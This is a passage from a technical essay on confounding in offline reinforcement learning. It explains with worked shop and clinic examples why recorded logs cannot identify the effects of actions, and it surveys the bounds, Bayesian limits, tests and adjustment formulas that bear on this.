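When the learner chooses the order, X no longer depends on U₁, so nothing cancels. Exactly one of U₁ and U₃ equals 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average profit is therefore 0.82 if the learner's action matches the state (x = s) and 0.18 if it doesn't. The table gives all the recorded and interventional values.

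| State s | Action x | How often the manager takes x | Average profit in the records | Average profit if the learner takes x | Chance of full inventory tomorrow, in the records | Chance of full inventory tomorrow, if the learner takes x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empty) | 0 (no order) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 0 (empty) | 1 (order) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1 (full) | 0 (no order) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
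| 1 (full) | 1 (order) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

The best policy that can see only the inventory is to order only when it is full. It earns 0.82 a day, which is worth 8.2 with a discount factor of 0.9. The manager earns 0.1 a day, worth 1. Tossing a coin every morning would be worth 5, and even the worst policy available to the learner, which always does the opposite of the best one, would be worth 1.8. The manager does worse than all of these because the error makes the manager more likely to choose the wrong action. Whatever the manager did on a given day, the other action would have made a profit with probability 0.9. This factor is missing from the log and accounts for the first row of the table, where 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

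A learner that takes the recorded averages for the true dynamics will find a reward of 0.1 everywhere. It will conclude that every policy is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 and that none is better than any other. (Bareinboim and colleagues print 9 for these values, apparently by mistake. They also give "order only when empty" as the best policy under the recorded dynamics, but this is just one way of breaking the tie, and its true value is 1.8.)

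This learner would be right if the shop worked differently:

X = S ⊕ U₁

Y = U₃

S′ = (S ∧ X) ⊕ U₂

The hidden variables have the same probabilities as before. The error still influences the manager's order but now has no other effect, so there is no confounding. Tomorrow's inventory is full with probability 0.1 in the first three rows of the table, where S ∧ X is 0, and with probability 0.9 in the last row, where S ∧ X is 1. Average profit is 0.1 in every row. All the recorded columns match, and so does the rest of the log. If both shops start with the same inventory and receive the same errors and shocks, their records will be identical day by day.

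In the second shop, however, the learner's actions would have the effects that the records suggest, and no policy would be worth more than 1. A learner with only the log therefore can't tell whether it could raise the value from 1 to 8.2 or not at all. The last line of the twin that Bareinboim and colleagues print is S′ = S ⊕ U₂. For days when the inventory is full and the manager doesn't order, this gives a probability of 0.9, but the records show 0.1. Replacing S with S ∧ X corrects the error.

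### Twins for other confounded MDPs

Bareinboim and colleagues state the general result as Proposition 1. For any model with the graph of a confounded MDP, there is another with the same graph, recorded transition probabilities and recorded average rewards, but different interventional transitions and rewards. The printed statement omits a necessary exception for states where the behaviour policy always takes the same action, since the records fix the effect of that action there exactly.

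When the confounder is memoryless, each step has a newly drawn list of the reward and next state that each action would produce. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state times the product of P(x, y, s′ | s) over its steps, where x is the action taken in state s, y is the reward and s′ is the next state. These probabilities depend only on which actions the behaviour policy takes and the list entries for those actions. Suppose the policy sometimes takes x in state s and sometimes takes another action. If rewards and next states can vary at all, changing the entries for x in the lists where the policy takes another action can change R(s, x) and T(s, x, s′) without changing the probability of any trajectory.

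Observing more of the history doesn't solve the problem either. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a matching result for partially observable MDPs. Suppose the log omits the inventory and the learner plans never to order. Its long-run average profit would be 0.5 a day in the original shop and 0.1 in the twin, but the recorded orders and profits from the two shops would be identical.

Ambiguity also exists in the opposite direction, from experiments to records. Imagine a third shop in which the error influences only the manager's order, as in the twin, but the two shocks have probability 0.82:

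Y = S ⊕ X ⊕ U₃

S′ = (S ∨ X) ⊕ U₂

A learner that chose the orders itself would get the same results here as in the original shop, but the manager, following the same habits, would earn 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.244 a day instead of 0.1. A learner that had only run experiments would therefore know the value of all its own policies but not how much the manager was earning.

### Pearl's causal hierarchy

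Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers, and the distinction between records and actions separates the first from the second.

The bottom layer of the causal hierarchy is association, P(y | x), for example how often patients who took a drug recovered. Passive records are enough to estimate this. The middle layer is intervention, P(y | do(x), z), for example how often patients who showed symptom z after a clinic gave everyone the drug would recover. According to Pearl's short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, such quantities can be estimated from randomised trials and sometimes calculated from a causal graph. The top layer is counterfactuals, P(y_x | x′, y′), for example whether a patient who died without the drug would have lived with it. Pearl holds that these require knowledge of the structural equations, or at least of some of their properties. *Complete Identification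 Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) states that each layer requires more detailed information than the one below. The transition and reward functions that a learner needs belong to the middle layer.

An example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* shows why the top layer, counterfactuals, is separate from the middle one, interventions. A coin flip decides who gets a treatment, and half the patients survive in both the treated and untreated groups. In one possible world, the treatment has no effect on anyone. In another, it saves half the patients and kills the other half. Records and experiments come out the same in both worlds. But a treated patient who died would have died without the treatment in the first world and survived without it in the second.

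Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard prove that such gaps are the norm. In their terms, a layer collapses to a lower one, for a given true model, if every model that agrees with the true one on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher layer. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem states that for almost all structural causal models, no layer collapses to a lower one.

"Almost all" here means all except a set with zero volume. Models that imply the same answer to every counterfactual question form a group, and a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1 describes each group, so the groups form a solid region in a space with many dimensions. The models in which some layer collapses take up zero volume in this region, just as a line takes up zero area in a square. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the region has zero probability of being one of them.

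The qualification is needed only at the top of the hierarchy, where experiments sometimes do settle every counterfactual (for example, if Y copies X), so it doesn't matter to a learner with a log. Between the bottom layer and the middle one there are no exceptions, and records alone never settle what every experiment would show. For any records, some model reproduces them with a hidden common cause and no effect of any recorded variable on any other. If one recorded variable does affect another, this model is wrong about that effect. If there are no such effects, we can add one that the records don't reveal, as Ibeling and Icard do by changing only what an untaken action would have done.

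The shop's log is also consistent with orders having no effect. In that case, tomorrow's inventory is full with probability 0.1 if today's is empty and 0.18 if today's is full, whatever the manager orders, and a hidden cause makes the orders coincide with deliveries that would have arrived anyway.

The theorem is very general but less specific than the formula for a single state and action. It guarantees that at least one interventional question can't be answered from the records, but it doesn't identify the question or show how far apart the possible answers are. The question a learner cares about might still be answerable.

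Ibeling and Icard extend the analysis to models with infinitely many variables, which an MDP needs if it runs forever. They also replace "zero volume" with a topological notion of smallness that has a direct statistical meaning. A hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests keeps the risk of wrongly accepting it below a fixed limit and, if it is true, becomes certain to detect it as data accumulate. The verifiable hypotheses are the open sets in a standard topology on probability distributions. Roughly, this means that a true verifiable hypothesis stays true under any sufficiently small change to the distribution. They prove that the cases where experiments settle all counterfactuals form a meagre set, which contains no open set except the empty one, so even unlimited ideal experiments could never verify that one is in such a case.

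That theorem concerns the upper boundary. At the lower boundary, which matters for transitions and rewards, there is nothing left to verify, because no set of records is enough by itself to answer every interventional question. A learner also can't use a test on its log to show that the log is free of confounding, since the confounded original shop and its unconfounded twin would give any test the same data.

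### Should the learner prefer the simpler model?

The twin shop is simpler than the original because it has no confounder and its profit doesn't depend on anything the shop does. Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, so a learner might choose the twin.

In the original shop, a learner that preferred the twin would wrongly conclude that orders have no effect on profit, and it would never order if placing an order took any effort. That policy is worth about 5, while the best one is worth 8.2. The log can't justify preferring the twin, because it is equally probable under both models, so seeing it shouldn't change the odds the learner assigns to them. Choosing the simpler model therefore relies on an assumption about which kinds of shop are common. That assumption may be reasonable, but it has to rest on knowledge from outside the log.

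Researchers who infer causal graphs from data openly make assumptions like this. A common one is faithfulness, which attributes independence between two variables in the data to a missing connection in the graph, not to effects that happen to cancel. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* calls such assumptions arguably mild and notes that they often let researchers recover part of the graph. Faithfulness would rule out the original shop, where profit looks unrelated to orders only because the error cancels exactly.

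Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that, for any given graph, the models that violate it have zero volume. But volume is a poor guide to which models occur in practice, because real hospitals and shops are not drawn at random from a smooth distribution. The same defence would also count against the twin, since models without confounding have zero volume among models in general. Ibeling and Icard point out that there are different kinds of negligible set and that it is reasonable to ask for a further reason before discarding one.

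When no effects cancel, a preference for simplicity may not even be enough to decide between the models. Suppose that half of a group of diabetes patients were treated, and that 80% of the treated patients reached their target, compared with 40% of the untreated ones. One simple explanation is that the drug works and there is no confounder, so treating everybody would give 80% and treating nobody 40%. Another is that the drug does nothing and kidney function explains the whole difference, so the rate would be 60% whether everybody or nobody was treated. Each explanation needs only one connection between drug and outcome, a direct effect in the first and a common cause in the second. But suppose the drug actually raises the success rate from 80% to 90% in patients with healthy kidneys and from 30% to 40% in those with impaired kidneys. These rates produce the recorded figures if 80% of the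 treated patients and 20% of the untreated ones have healthy kidneys. The drug's true benefit is then 10 percentage points, whereas under the simple explanations it would be 40 points or zero.

A formal result also suggests that a compact description of the records may leave out the effects of actions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many bits it takes to specify the answers to all questions in a causal layer, such as the observational or interventional layer. In one family of models, a description of fixed length is enough for all the observational answers, but the interventional answers need a number of bits that grows with the square of the model's size, even if the learner has infinite observational data. The shortest summary of a log can therefore omit nearly everything an agent needs to know before acting. This is a worst-case result about specially structured models,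 so it doesn't show how large the gap is in a typical hospital.

### Are the twins contrived?

The shop example is contrived, and so is one in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. In that example, treatment and survival are independent in the records, and half of each group survives, but treating everyone would raise survival to three-quarters. This is because the equations include a term that applies only when patients of a certain type are treated, and in the records patients of that type are never treated. A sceptic could reasonably say that mechanisms designed to be undetectable in the records are not worth worrying about.

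The general argument assumes only that the cases where the behaviour policy chose x might respond to x differently from the others. Any doctor who looks at the patient before prescribing can create such a difference. The diabetes charts fit a clinic where doctors tend to give the drug to patients with healthy kidneys. They fit equally well a clinic where doctors choose more or less at random and the drug works for 80% of patients. Both clinics are plausible, but treating everyone would succeed for 65% of patients in the first and 80% in the second.

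A stronger complaint is that the difference may be too small to matter. A twin whose transition probabilities differ from the true ones by one part in a million is enough to prove that they are not identifiable, but a difference that small would not matter to a learner. Neither Proposition 1 nor the Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that the difference is ever large enough to matter. Its size depends on how often the behaviour policy took the action and on how different the remaining cases are. The learner can get the first from the log, and outside knowledge about doctors and patients may help a lot with the second. Without such knowledge, the learner can still calculate the most extreme values that the formula allows.

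### Are the differences real if no record shows them?

An empiricist might object that two models that agree on every possible record are the same theory in different notation, so it makes no sense to ask which is true.

"Every possible record" doesn't include records of the learner's own actions. If it did, this objection would be serious. If the learner runs the original shop and orders only when the inventory is full, it will make a profit on about 82 days in 100. In the twin, it will do so on about 10. The models therefore make different predictions about events that anyone could watch, and agree only about what happens while the manager stays in charge. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) attributes to Woodward the interventionist account of causation, under which a causal claim is a claim about what would happen under interventions.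 By that standard, the difference between the two shops is causal.

The objection is stronger against counterfactuals about individuals. No experiment can show whether a particular patient who died under treatment would have lived without it, and *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* cites Dawid as a sceptic about the counterfactual layer and Maudlin as a sceptic about the middle one. The missing factor in the formula is also counterfactual, since it refers to what x would have done in cases that received something else, but rearranging the formula gives it in terms of the recorded rates and P(y | s, do(x)), which an experiment can measure. A reader who doubts claims about what would have happened to individual patients can treat the factor as shorthand for this calculation, and the argument still holds.

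The empiricist is right if the learner only has to predict how the shop will do while the manager stays in charge. The two models are interchangeable for that purpose, so the learner loses nothing by using the simpler one.

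## Why more data does not remove the ambiguity

A larger sample brings the frequencies in the log closer to the probabilities that generated it, but it cannot reveal anything beyond those probabilities. Pearl points out that nobody can compute the answer to a causal question from the data alone, "nor from the distributions that govern the data".

Kausik and colleagues prove this for sequential problems with a pair of environments small enough to work through by hand. Like the inventory shop and its twin, the two environments generate identical records. Their amount of confounding can be adjusted, so we can see how the learner's error depends on it and on the number of steps.

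### Two environments with the same log

Each environment has two states and two actions. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and state 2 gives 0. The confounder is a memoryless hidden variable u, drawn afresh as 1 or 2 at every step. Action 1 leads to state 1 if u = 2 and to state 2 if u = 1, whatever the current state. This is the case z = 0 in Kausik and colleagues' notation. They leave the effect of action 2 partly open, and we let it lead to each state with probability 1/2.

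The environments differ in how often u = 2 and in how the behaviour policy depends on u. A number ε between 0 and 0.5 controls both differences. The figures below use ε = 0.25.

| | Favourable environment | Unfavourable environment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with u = 2 | 75% | 25% |
| How often the behaviour policy takes action 1 when u = 2 | 25% | 75% |
| How often the behaviour policy takes action 1 when u = 1 | 75% | 25% |
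| Steps with action 1, then state 1 | 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75% | 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% |
| Steps with action 1, then state 2 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% | 0.75 × 0.25 = 18.75% |
| Steps with action 2 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Recorded chance of state 1 after action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of state 1 if the learner takes action 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the favourable environment, action 1 usually works, but the behaviour policy tends to take it when it will fail. In the unfavourable environment, action 1 usually fails, but the policy tends to take it when it will work. The outcomes recorded at each step therefore have the same probabilities in both environments. Because the steps are independent, whole trajectories of any length also have the same probabilities in both.

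Suppose the target policy takes action 1 at each of 10 steps and collects the reward of each state it reaches. Its value is 7.5 in the favourable environment and 2.5 in the unfavourable one. Always taking action 2 has a value of 5 in both, so the best policy also differs between the two environments.

The confounding in this example is strong but not absurd. A common measure is the sensitivity parameter Γ, a limit on how far the hidden variable can shift the odds of a recorded action. The behaviour policy takes action 1 on 37.5% of steps, which gives odds of 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6. For the value of u that makes action 1 more likely, the odds are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. The ratio is 5, and no other shift in the example is larger, so Γ = 5. (Kausik and colleagues' formula for Γ contains ε² where their definition gives 2ε², which would make it about 3.9, and their closing lines swap the values of the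 two environments. Neither slip affects the theorem.)

### A lower bound on the error for any number of records

An estimator takes a log and returns a number v as the value of the target policy. Whatever v is, its distances from the two true values add up to at least the gap between them:

|v − 7.5| + |v − 2.5| ≥ 5

The log has the same distribution in both environments, and so does v. Averaging the inequality over all possible logs shows that the expected errors in the favourable and unfavourable environments add up to at least 5, so at least one of them is 2.5 or more.

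The argument does not depend on the sample size n, so the bound holds for 10 records and for 10 billion. It also holds for every method, including neural networks and randomized methods. It holds even if the learner is given every number in the table and has to determine only which environment it is in. No method can guarantee an error below 2.5, and an estimator that returns 5 regardless of the log has an error of exactly 2.5 in both environments.

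A similar argument applies to intervals. If an interval has a 95% chance of containing the truth in each environment, it must contain both 2.5 and 7.5 at least 90% of the time. Any method that usually reports an interval too narrow to contain both values will fall below 95% coverage in at least one environment.

### Intervals that shrink around the wrong number

Standard software will nevertheless report narrower intervals as the log grows. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the recorded frequency, and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, the number of records of action 1. The table gives the interval when exactly half of these records lead to state 1. Its last column gives the chance, across all possible logs, that such an interval contains the true probability.

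| Records of action 1 | 95% interval for the chance of state 1 | Implied value over 10 steps | Chance that the interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.255 to 0.745 | 2.55 to 7.45 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.402 to 0.598 | 4.02 to 5.98 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 4.90 to 5.10 | Practically zero |

With 16 records, the interval sometimes includes the true value because an unrepresentative sample happens to shift the interval toward it. This happens less often with larger samples. The interval correctly measures sampling uncertainty, but the error here comes from confounding, so a larger log makes the analyst more confident in an incorrect estimate.

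### Bayesian learners

Bayesian updating does not remove the ambiguity either. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 on the favourable environment and updates them as records arrive. Each possible log has the same probability in both environments, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 however many records it sees. Its estimate of the target policy's value therefore stays at its starting value of 0.75 × 7.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 6.25.

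Real learners consider many more than two models, and the records rule some of them out. Gustafson (2011) explains in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, in general, as the sample grows, the posterior distribution concentrates on the true values of the unknown quantities that determine the distribution of the records. For all other unknown quantities, it converges to the prior distribution given those values. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) also finds that the data only locate a region and that the prior determines the probabilities within it. As a result, *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) notes, the width of the posterior typically stays roughly constant in large samples instead of shrinking in proportion to 1/√n, as it normally would.

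In the diabetes charts, half the patients got the drug, and 80% of those patients reached their target. If everyone were treated, the success rate would be 0.40 + 0.5q, where q is the unknown rate at which the untreated patients would have reached their target on the drug. Suppose an analyst considers all values of q from 0 to 1 equally likely, whatever the recorded rates are. With unlimited charts, the posterior for the success rate of treating everyone becomes uniform between 0.40 and 0.90, and its middle 95% runs from about 0.41 to 0.89, which includes the true rate of 0.65.

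This interval leaves out both ends of the range, although values there fit the charts just as well. *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Moon and Schorfheide, 2012) shows that this is typical in large samples, where the Bayesian set of most probable values excludes part of the estimated range, while a frequentist confidence set extends slightly beyond it.

The excluded part matters if the true value lies in it. If q were 0.01, the true success rate would be 0.405, and with enough charts the Bayesian interval would always miss it. *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) explains that, in large samples, the chance that the interval includes any given true value is either 0% or 100%. The stated 95% is correct only as an average over the prior. It holds across many studies if their true values come from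 the distribution the analyst assumed.

Gustafson also proves that the interval is no more reliable when the prior matches the records well. Given any recorded rates, the prior probability that the interval misses the true value is 5%. An analyst who predicted the 80% success rate therefore has no more reason to trust the interval than one who was surprised by it.

A stronger prior gives a narrower interval, but the extra precision comes entirely from the analyst's beliefs. If the analyst is sure that q lies between 0.75 and 0.85, because untreated patients seem much like treated ones, the posterior will stay between 0.775 and 0.825 and never reach 0.65. That belief might be well founded, but the charts can't correct it if it is wrong.

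Gustafson finds that the shape of the posterior inside the range can still be useful. In one of his examples, a randomised trial, some patients never take the treatment and others always do, regardless of their assignment. With unlimited data, the full posterior typically gives the true effect about 12% more probability density than a uniform distribution over the range. But he calculates this by drawing the true effects from the analyst's own prior, so the gain depends on having a good prior. To measure what the data add beyond the end points of the range, he also compares the full posterior with one that uses only those end points, and the gain is just 2.4%.

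### How the error grows with the horizon

In Kausik and colleagues' construction with a horizon of H steps, the target policy has a value of H(0.5 + ε) in the favourable environment and H(0.5 − ε) in the unfavourable one. No estimator can guarantee an error below εH, half the difference between these values.

| ε | Γ | Values for 10 steps | Unavoidable error, 10 steps | Unavoidable error, 100 steps |
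|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 5.1 or 4.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 7.5 or 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 0.49 | About 4,900 | 9.9 or 0.1 | 4.9 | 49 |

Their Theorem 1 applies to both ends of this table. If nothing limits the confounding, ε can be close to 0.5, and the unavoidable error is then close to H/2. A learner with no log could guarantee an error of at most H/2 by guessing the midpoint of the possible values, so the log barely improves that guarantee. The example is extreme, since the behaviour policy takes action 1 on only 2% of steps when ε = 0.49.

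Limiting the confounding reduces the unavoidable error, but the value is identifiable only if Γ = 1, when the behaviour policy ignores the hidden variable. For Γ slightly above 1, the unavoidable error is about (Γ − 1)H/4, where H is the horizon. Kausik and colleagues also prove that, when Γ is close to 1, the error of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, is at most on the order of (Γ − 1)H² with unlimited data. These results leave open whether the best achievable worst-case error grows in proportion to H or faster.

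An error of ε per step adds up in proportion to the horizon, so the total error stays the same fraction of the largest possible value. Growth with the square of the horizon would be worse, because that fraction would rise with each extra step.

### When the hidden variable has a memory

These guarantees for fitted Q-evaluation depend on the confounder being memoryless. Kausik and colleagues' Theorem 6 shows that the method can fail badly when a hidden variable persists, even if the behaviour policy ignores it.

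Fitted Q-evaluation works backwards from the last step. It estimates the value of an action in a state by averaging the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state under the target policy. The average includes every record of that state and action at that step, regardless of how the trajectory reached that state.

In Kausik and colleagues' example, the hidden variable works like a switch that starts on and turns off permanently the first time the agent takes action 2. While the switch is on, action 1 always leads to state 1. In every other case, the next state is state 1 with probability 1/H. The agent starts in state 1 and earns a reward of 1 each time it takes action 1 there. A target policy that always takes action 1 keeps the switch on and earns a total reward of H.

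The behaviour policy chooses its action by a fair coin toss at each step. By step 20, the switch is still on in only about one trajectory in 500,000. Even among trajectories in state 1 at that step, it is on in about 1 in 5,000 when H = 100. Fitted Q-evaluation therefore estimates that action 1 nearly always leads out of state 1. With H = 100 and unlimited data, it gives a value of about 7.8, although the true value is 100. Its estimate grows only logarithmically with H. Any method designed to return a lower value than fitted Q-evaluation will have at least as large an error.

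The target policy's value is identifiable here because the coin tosses make the log a randomised experiment. A learner could select the trajectories in which the coin chose action 1 every time and average their returns. With enough records this would give the right answer, but only one trajectory in 1,024 qualifies when the horizon is 10, and about one in 10³⁰ when it is 100. Theorem 6 therefore concerns one family of methods, whereas Theorem 1 applies to every method.

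### What larger samples do buy

Larger samples improve estimates of everything determined by the distribution of the records, including the conditional distributions of the observed variables, the behaviour policy's average response to each recorded state, and that policy's value. Larger samples also show which actions the policy never takes.

A larger sample also helps to locate the range of answers consistent with the records. In the diabetes example, an analyst can estimate the two ends of that range and add a 95% margin for sampling error at each end. The resulting interval is about 0.30 to 0.96 with 100 charts, about 0.39 to 0.91 with 10,000, and 0.40 to 0.90 with unlimited charts. The last interval is as wide as the share of patients who didn't get the drug, and more charts from the same doctors can't narrow it. But it contains the true value, so it rules out the claim that the drug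 would work for 95% of patients.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a Bayesian posterior converges on the whole set of values that the data distribution allows. For confounded MDPs with an assumed limit on Γ, Kausik and colleagues prove that their estimated lower bound on a policy's value converges to the bound that unlimited data would give. That bound may still be well below the policy's true value.

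### More rows or a new kind of data

Richer data, such as more columns, longer trajectories or more varied sources, can help only if the candidate models imply different distributions for the new data. If they imply the same distribution, the addition can't distinguish between the models any more than extra rows would.

More columns can help a great deal. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) mentions decision-makers who had access to more information than the data capture, and the obvious remedy is to record that information. In the two-environment example, u = 2 on 75% of steps in one environment and 25% in the other, so if the data had a column for u, its more common value after 20 steps would identify the right environment about 99% of the time. A column unrelated to u would not help, however many records it had. In a hospital, a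 thousand laboratory values may still leave out the patient's distress, which the doctor saw and responded to. Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment, such as a side effect, can even introduce a new bias.

Whether longer trajectories help depends on how the hidden variable behaves. With a memoryless confounder, one trajectory of 10,000 steps contains the same information about the dynamics as 1,000 trajectories of 10 steps, so extra length only adds rows of data. With a trajectory-level confounder, every step provides more evidence about the same hidden value, and under further conditions a learner can group long trajectories that share it. This requires an assumption about how the hidden variable behaves over time. *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts its own assumption of this kind with the unconstrained case, in which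 each trajectory has a separate, unrestricted hidden value at each time.

Collecting more trajectories also doesn't help if they are all too short to reach the states where the candidate environments differ. Kausik and colleagues construct environments whose states are strings of bits. Each recorded trajectory starts from all zeros, and at most one bit changes at each step. The environments differ only when nearly all the bits are ones. If the strings have 40 bits and the trajectories have 10 steps, no trajectory reaches those states, yet the difference greatly affects the value of a policy that starts from all ones. The behaviour policy chooses actions by coin toss, so the ambiguity comes from missing coverage rather than confounding, and longer trajectories would resolve it.

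Pooling data from more hospitals helps if the hospitals treat similar patients differently. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of diabetes patients, and the drug works equally well there, but its doctors treat everyone with healthy kidneys and 80% of those with impaired kidneys. It treats 90% of its patients, and about 68% of those treated reach their target. The second hospital's records alone put the success rate from treating everyone between 0.61 and 0.71, compared with 0.40 to 0.90 from the first hospital's records.

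The analyst has to keep track of which hospital each chart came from. If the analyst pools equal numbers of charts from the two hospitals without that label, the range is about 0.51 to 0.81, wider than the second hospital's range alone. The narrower range also depends on the assumption that the patients and the drug's effects are the same at both hospitals. Without that assumption, the second hospital's records provide no information about what would happen at the first.

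### Testing for hidden confounding

*Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) describes the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding as impossible to verify with offline data and often false in practice.

Like the inventory shop, the favourable and unfavourable environments have an unconfounded twin that produces the same data. In this twin, the behaviour policy ignores the hidden variable and takes action 1 on 37.5% of steps, and action 1 leads to state 1 half the time. A test for confounding with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm in the twin therefore has exactly a 5% chance of raising an alarm in either confounded environment. This is no better than ignoring the log and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

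Testing a predictive model on held-out records, splitting the log into random halves or comparing several algorithms can catch sampling noise and programming errors, but these usual checks cannot detect confounding either.

An analyst can sometimes detect a persistent hidden variable from a log. If patients who responded badly to their first two treatments tend to respond worse to the third than other patients with the same recorded state and treatment, then the recorded state omits something that persists. This is evidence against a memoryless model but not evidence of confounding, because a genetic condition would produce the same pattern even if a coin toss decided every treatment. Testing for confounding from one log alone requires further assumptions, such as a known causal structure that rules out some patterns in the records.

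Data of a different kind, most directly from a small randomised trial, can test whether the charts are biased. Suppose that 100 patients from the same population as the diabetes charts get the drug regardless of their kidney function, and 65 reach their target. If the charts' rate of 80% held for the whole population, a result that low would happen less than once in 1,000 trials. The trial would therefore reveal a bias that even a million charts could not. If the trial recruited a different sort of patient, that difference could also explain the gap.

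When a trial is impossible, records from several places may serve instead. *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (2022) takes this approach. A simple test compares the recorded success rates of the two hospitals, which are 80% and 68%. If the patients and the drug's effects are the same in both, and neither hospital's records are confounded, the rates should be equal apart from sampling noise. They differ, so at least one of these assumptions is false, but the comparison does not show which. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because two hospitals whose doctors follow the same habits would have the same bias.

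Analysts can also look at an outcome that the action couldn't have affected. If patients on the diabetes drug had fewer falls than other patients in the year before they started taking it, the drug can't be the reason, and they were probably already less frail. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the hidden variable might have nothing to do with falls.

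## Assumptions and measurements that make the dynamics identifiable

When two environments generate the same log, a learner can tell them apart only by assuming something that is false in one of them or by measuring something new that differs between them. Researchers have derived formulas for several combinations of assumptions and measurements that express transitions, rewards or policy values using only recorded quantities. A learner that randomises its own actions doesn't need these formulas. An analyst who does need one has to pick the formula whose claims are easiest to defend, because each depends on some claim that the log can't fully test.

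### Estimation when nothing is hidden

The most common claim is the no-unobserved-confounding assumption. If it holds and the log has coverage, P(s′ | s, do(x)) equals P(s′ | s, x), and there are two standard ways to compute the value of a target policy π. Dynamic programming estimates T and R by counting and puts them into the Bellman equation. Inverse propensity weighting does without T and R. It averages the recorded rewards, giving more weight to actions that the target policy takes more often than the behaviour policy π_b:

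V(π) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ w₀w₁…w_t Y_t ], where w_k = π(X_k | S_k) / π_b(X_k | S_k)

With unlimited data the two methods agree. In a single state s, the weighted average reward is

Σₓ π_b(x | s) × [π(x | s) / π_b(x | s)] × E[Y | s, x] = Σₓ π(x | s) E[Y | s, x]

and the right-hand side is the reward term of the Bellman equation. Repeating this step backwards from the end of the trajectory gives the same result for later rewards.

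If the diabetes charts recorded kidney function, dynamic programming would give the correct success rate of 0.65 for treating everyone. Weighting would give the same rate. Of all patients, 36% had healthy kidneys, got the drug and reached the target, while 4% had impaired kidneys, got the drug and reached the target. Doctors treated 80% of patients with healthy kidneys and 20% of those with impaired kidneys, so the weighted estimate is 0.36 / 0.8 + 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.65.

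Without the kidney column, both methods give 0.80. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the assumption holds.

The methods do differ in finite samples. Over long horizons, inverse propensity weighting can put nearly all the weight on a few trajectories. Dynamic programming usually has much less sampling error, but it requires the recorded state to be Markov, which it is not in the earlier example with a hidden switch.

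### Recording the right variables

The back-door criterion tells an analyst which variables to record when the action has hidden causes. A set of variables C satisfies it for the effect of X on Y if X affects none of them and they block every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Including the middle variable of a chain (A → B → D) or a fork (A ← B → D) blocks that path. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← D), the path is blocked already, and including B or any of its effects opens it. If the criterion holds,

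P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c)

The formula works because, among cases with the same c, the remaining variation in the action has no common cause with the outcome.

In the two-environment construction from the previous section, action 1 leads to state 1 exactly when the hidden variable u equals 2. If the log records u, the formula gives the true values, which are 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.75 in the favourable environment and 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25 in the unfavourable one, although the recorded rate is 0.5 in both.

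The analyst may not need u itself if the log records what the decision-maker responded to. Suppose that in the favourable environment the behaviour policy responded only to a sensor reading of u that is wrong 10% of the time. The reading is then 2 on 70% of steps. Action 1 leads to state 1 on 96.4% of those steps and on 25% of the rest, so its overall probability of leading to state 1 is 0.7 × 0.964 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Logging the reading is enough to recover this probability because u influenced the action only through it.

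When there are several decisions, some variables are both effects of earlier actions and causes of later ones. In the two-stage treatment for alcohol dependence, the patient's response after two months depends on the first treatment and influences the physician's choice of the second. Suppose 60% of patients respond to medication and 30% to therapy, and 70% of responders and 20% of non-responders end up abstinent whatever the second treatment. Comparing medication with therapy among patients with the same response would show no difference in abstinence. But overall, medication leads to abstinence in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50% of patients and therapy in 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 35%.

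The sequential back-door criterion handles this by adjusting for each decision in turn. At each step it requires recorded variables that block the back-door paths from the current action to the outcome, with later actions treated as set from outside. For two decisions the formula is

P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ P(y | c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂) P(c₂ | c₁, x₁) P(c₁)

where the sum runs over c₁ and c₂. The middle factor lets the first action change c₂, which the simple comparison did not allow. In an MDP without confounding, the current state can serve as c at each step, and the formula becomes the Bellman equation written out in full.

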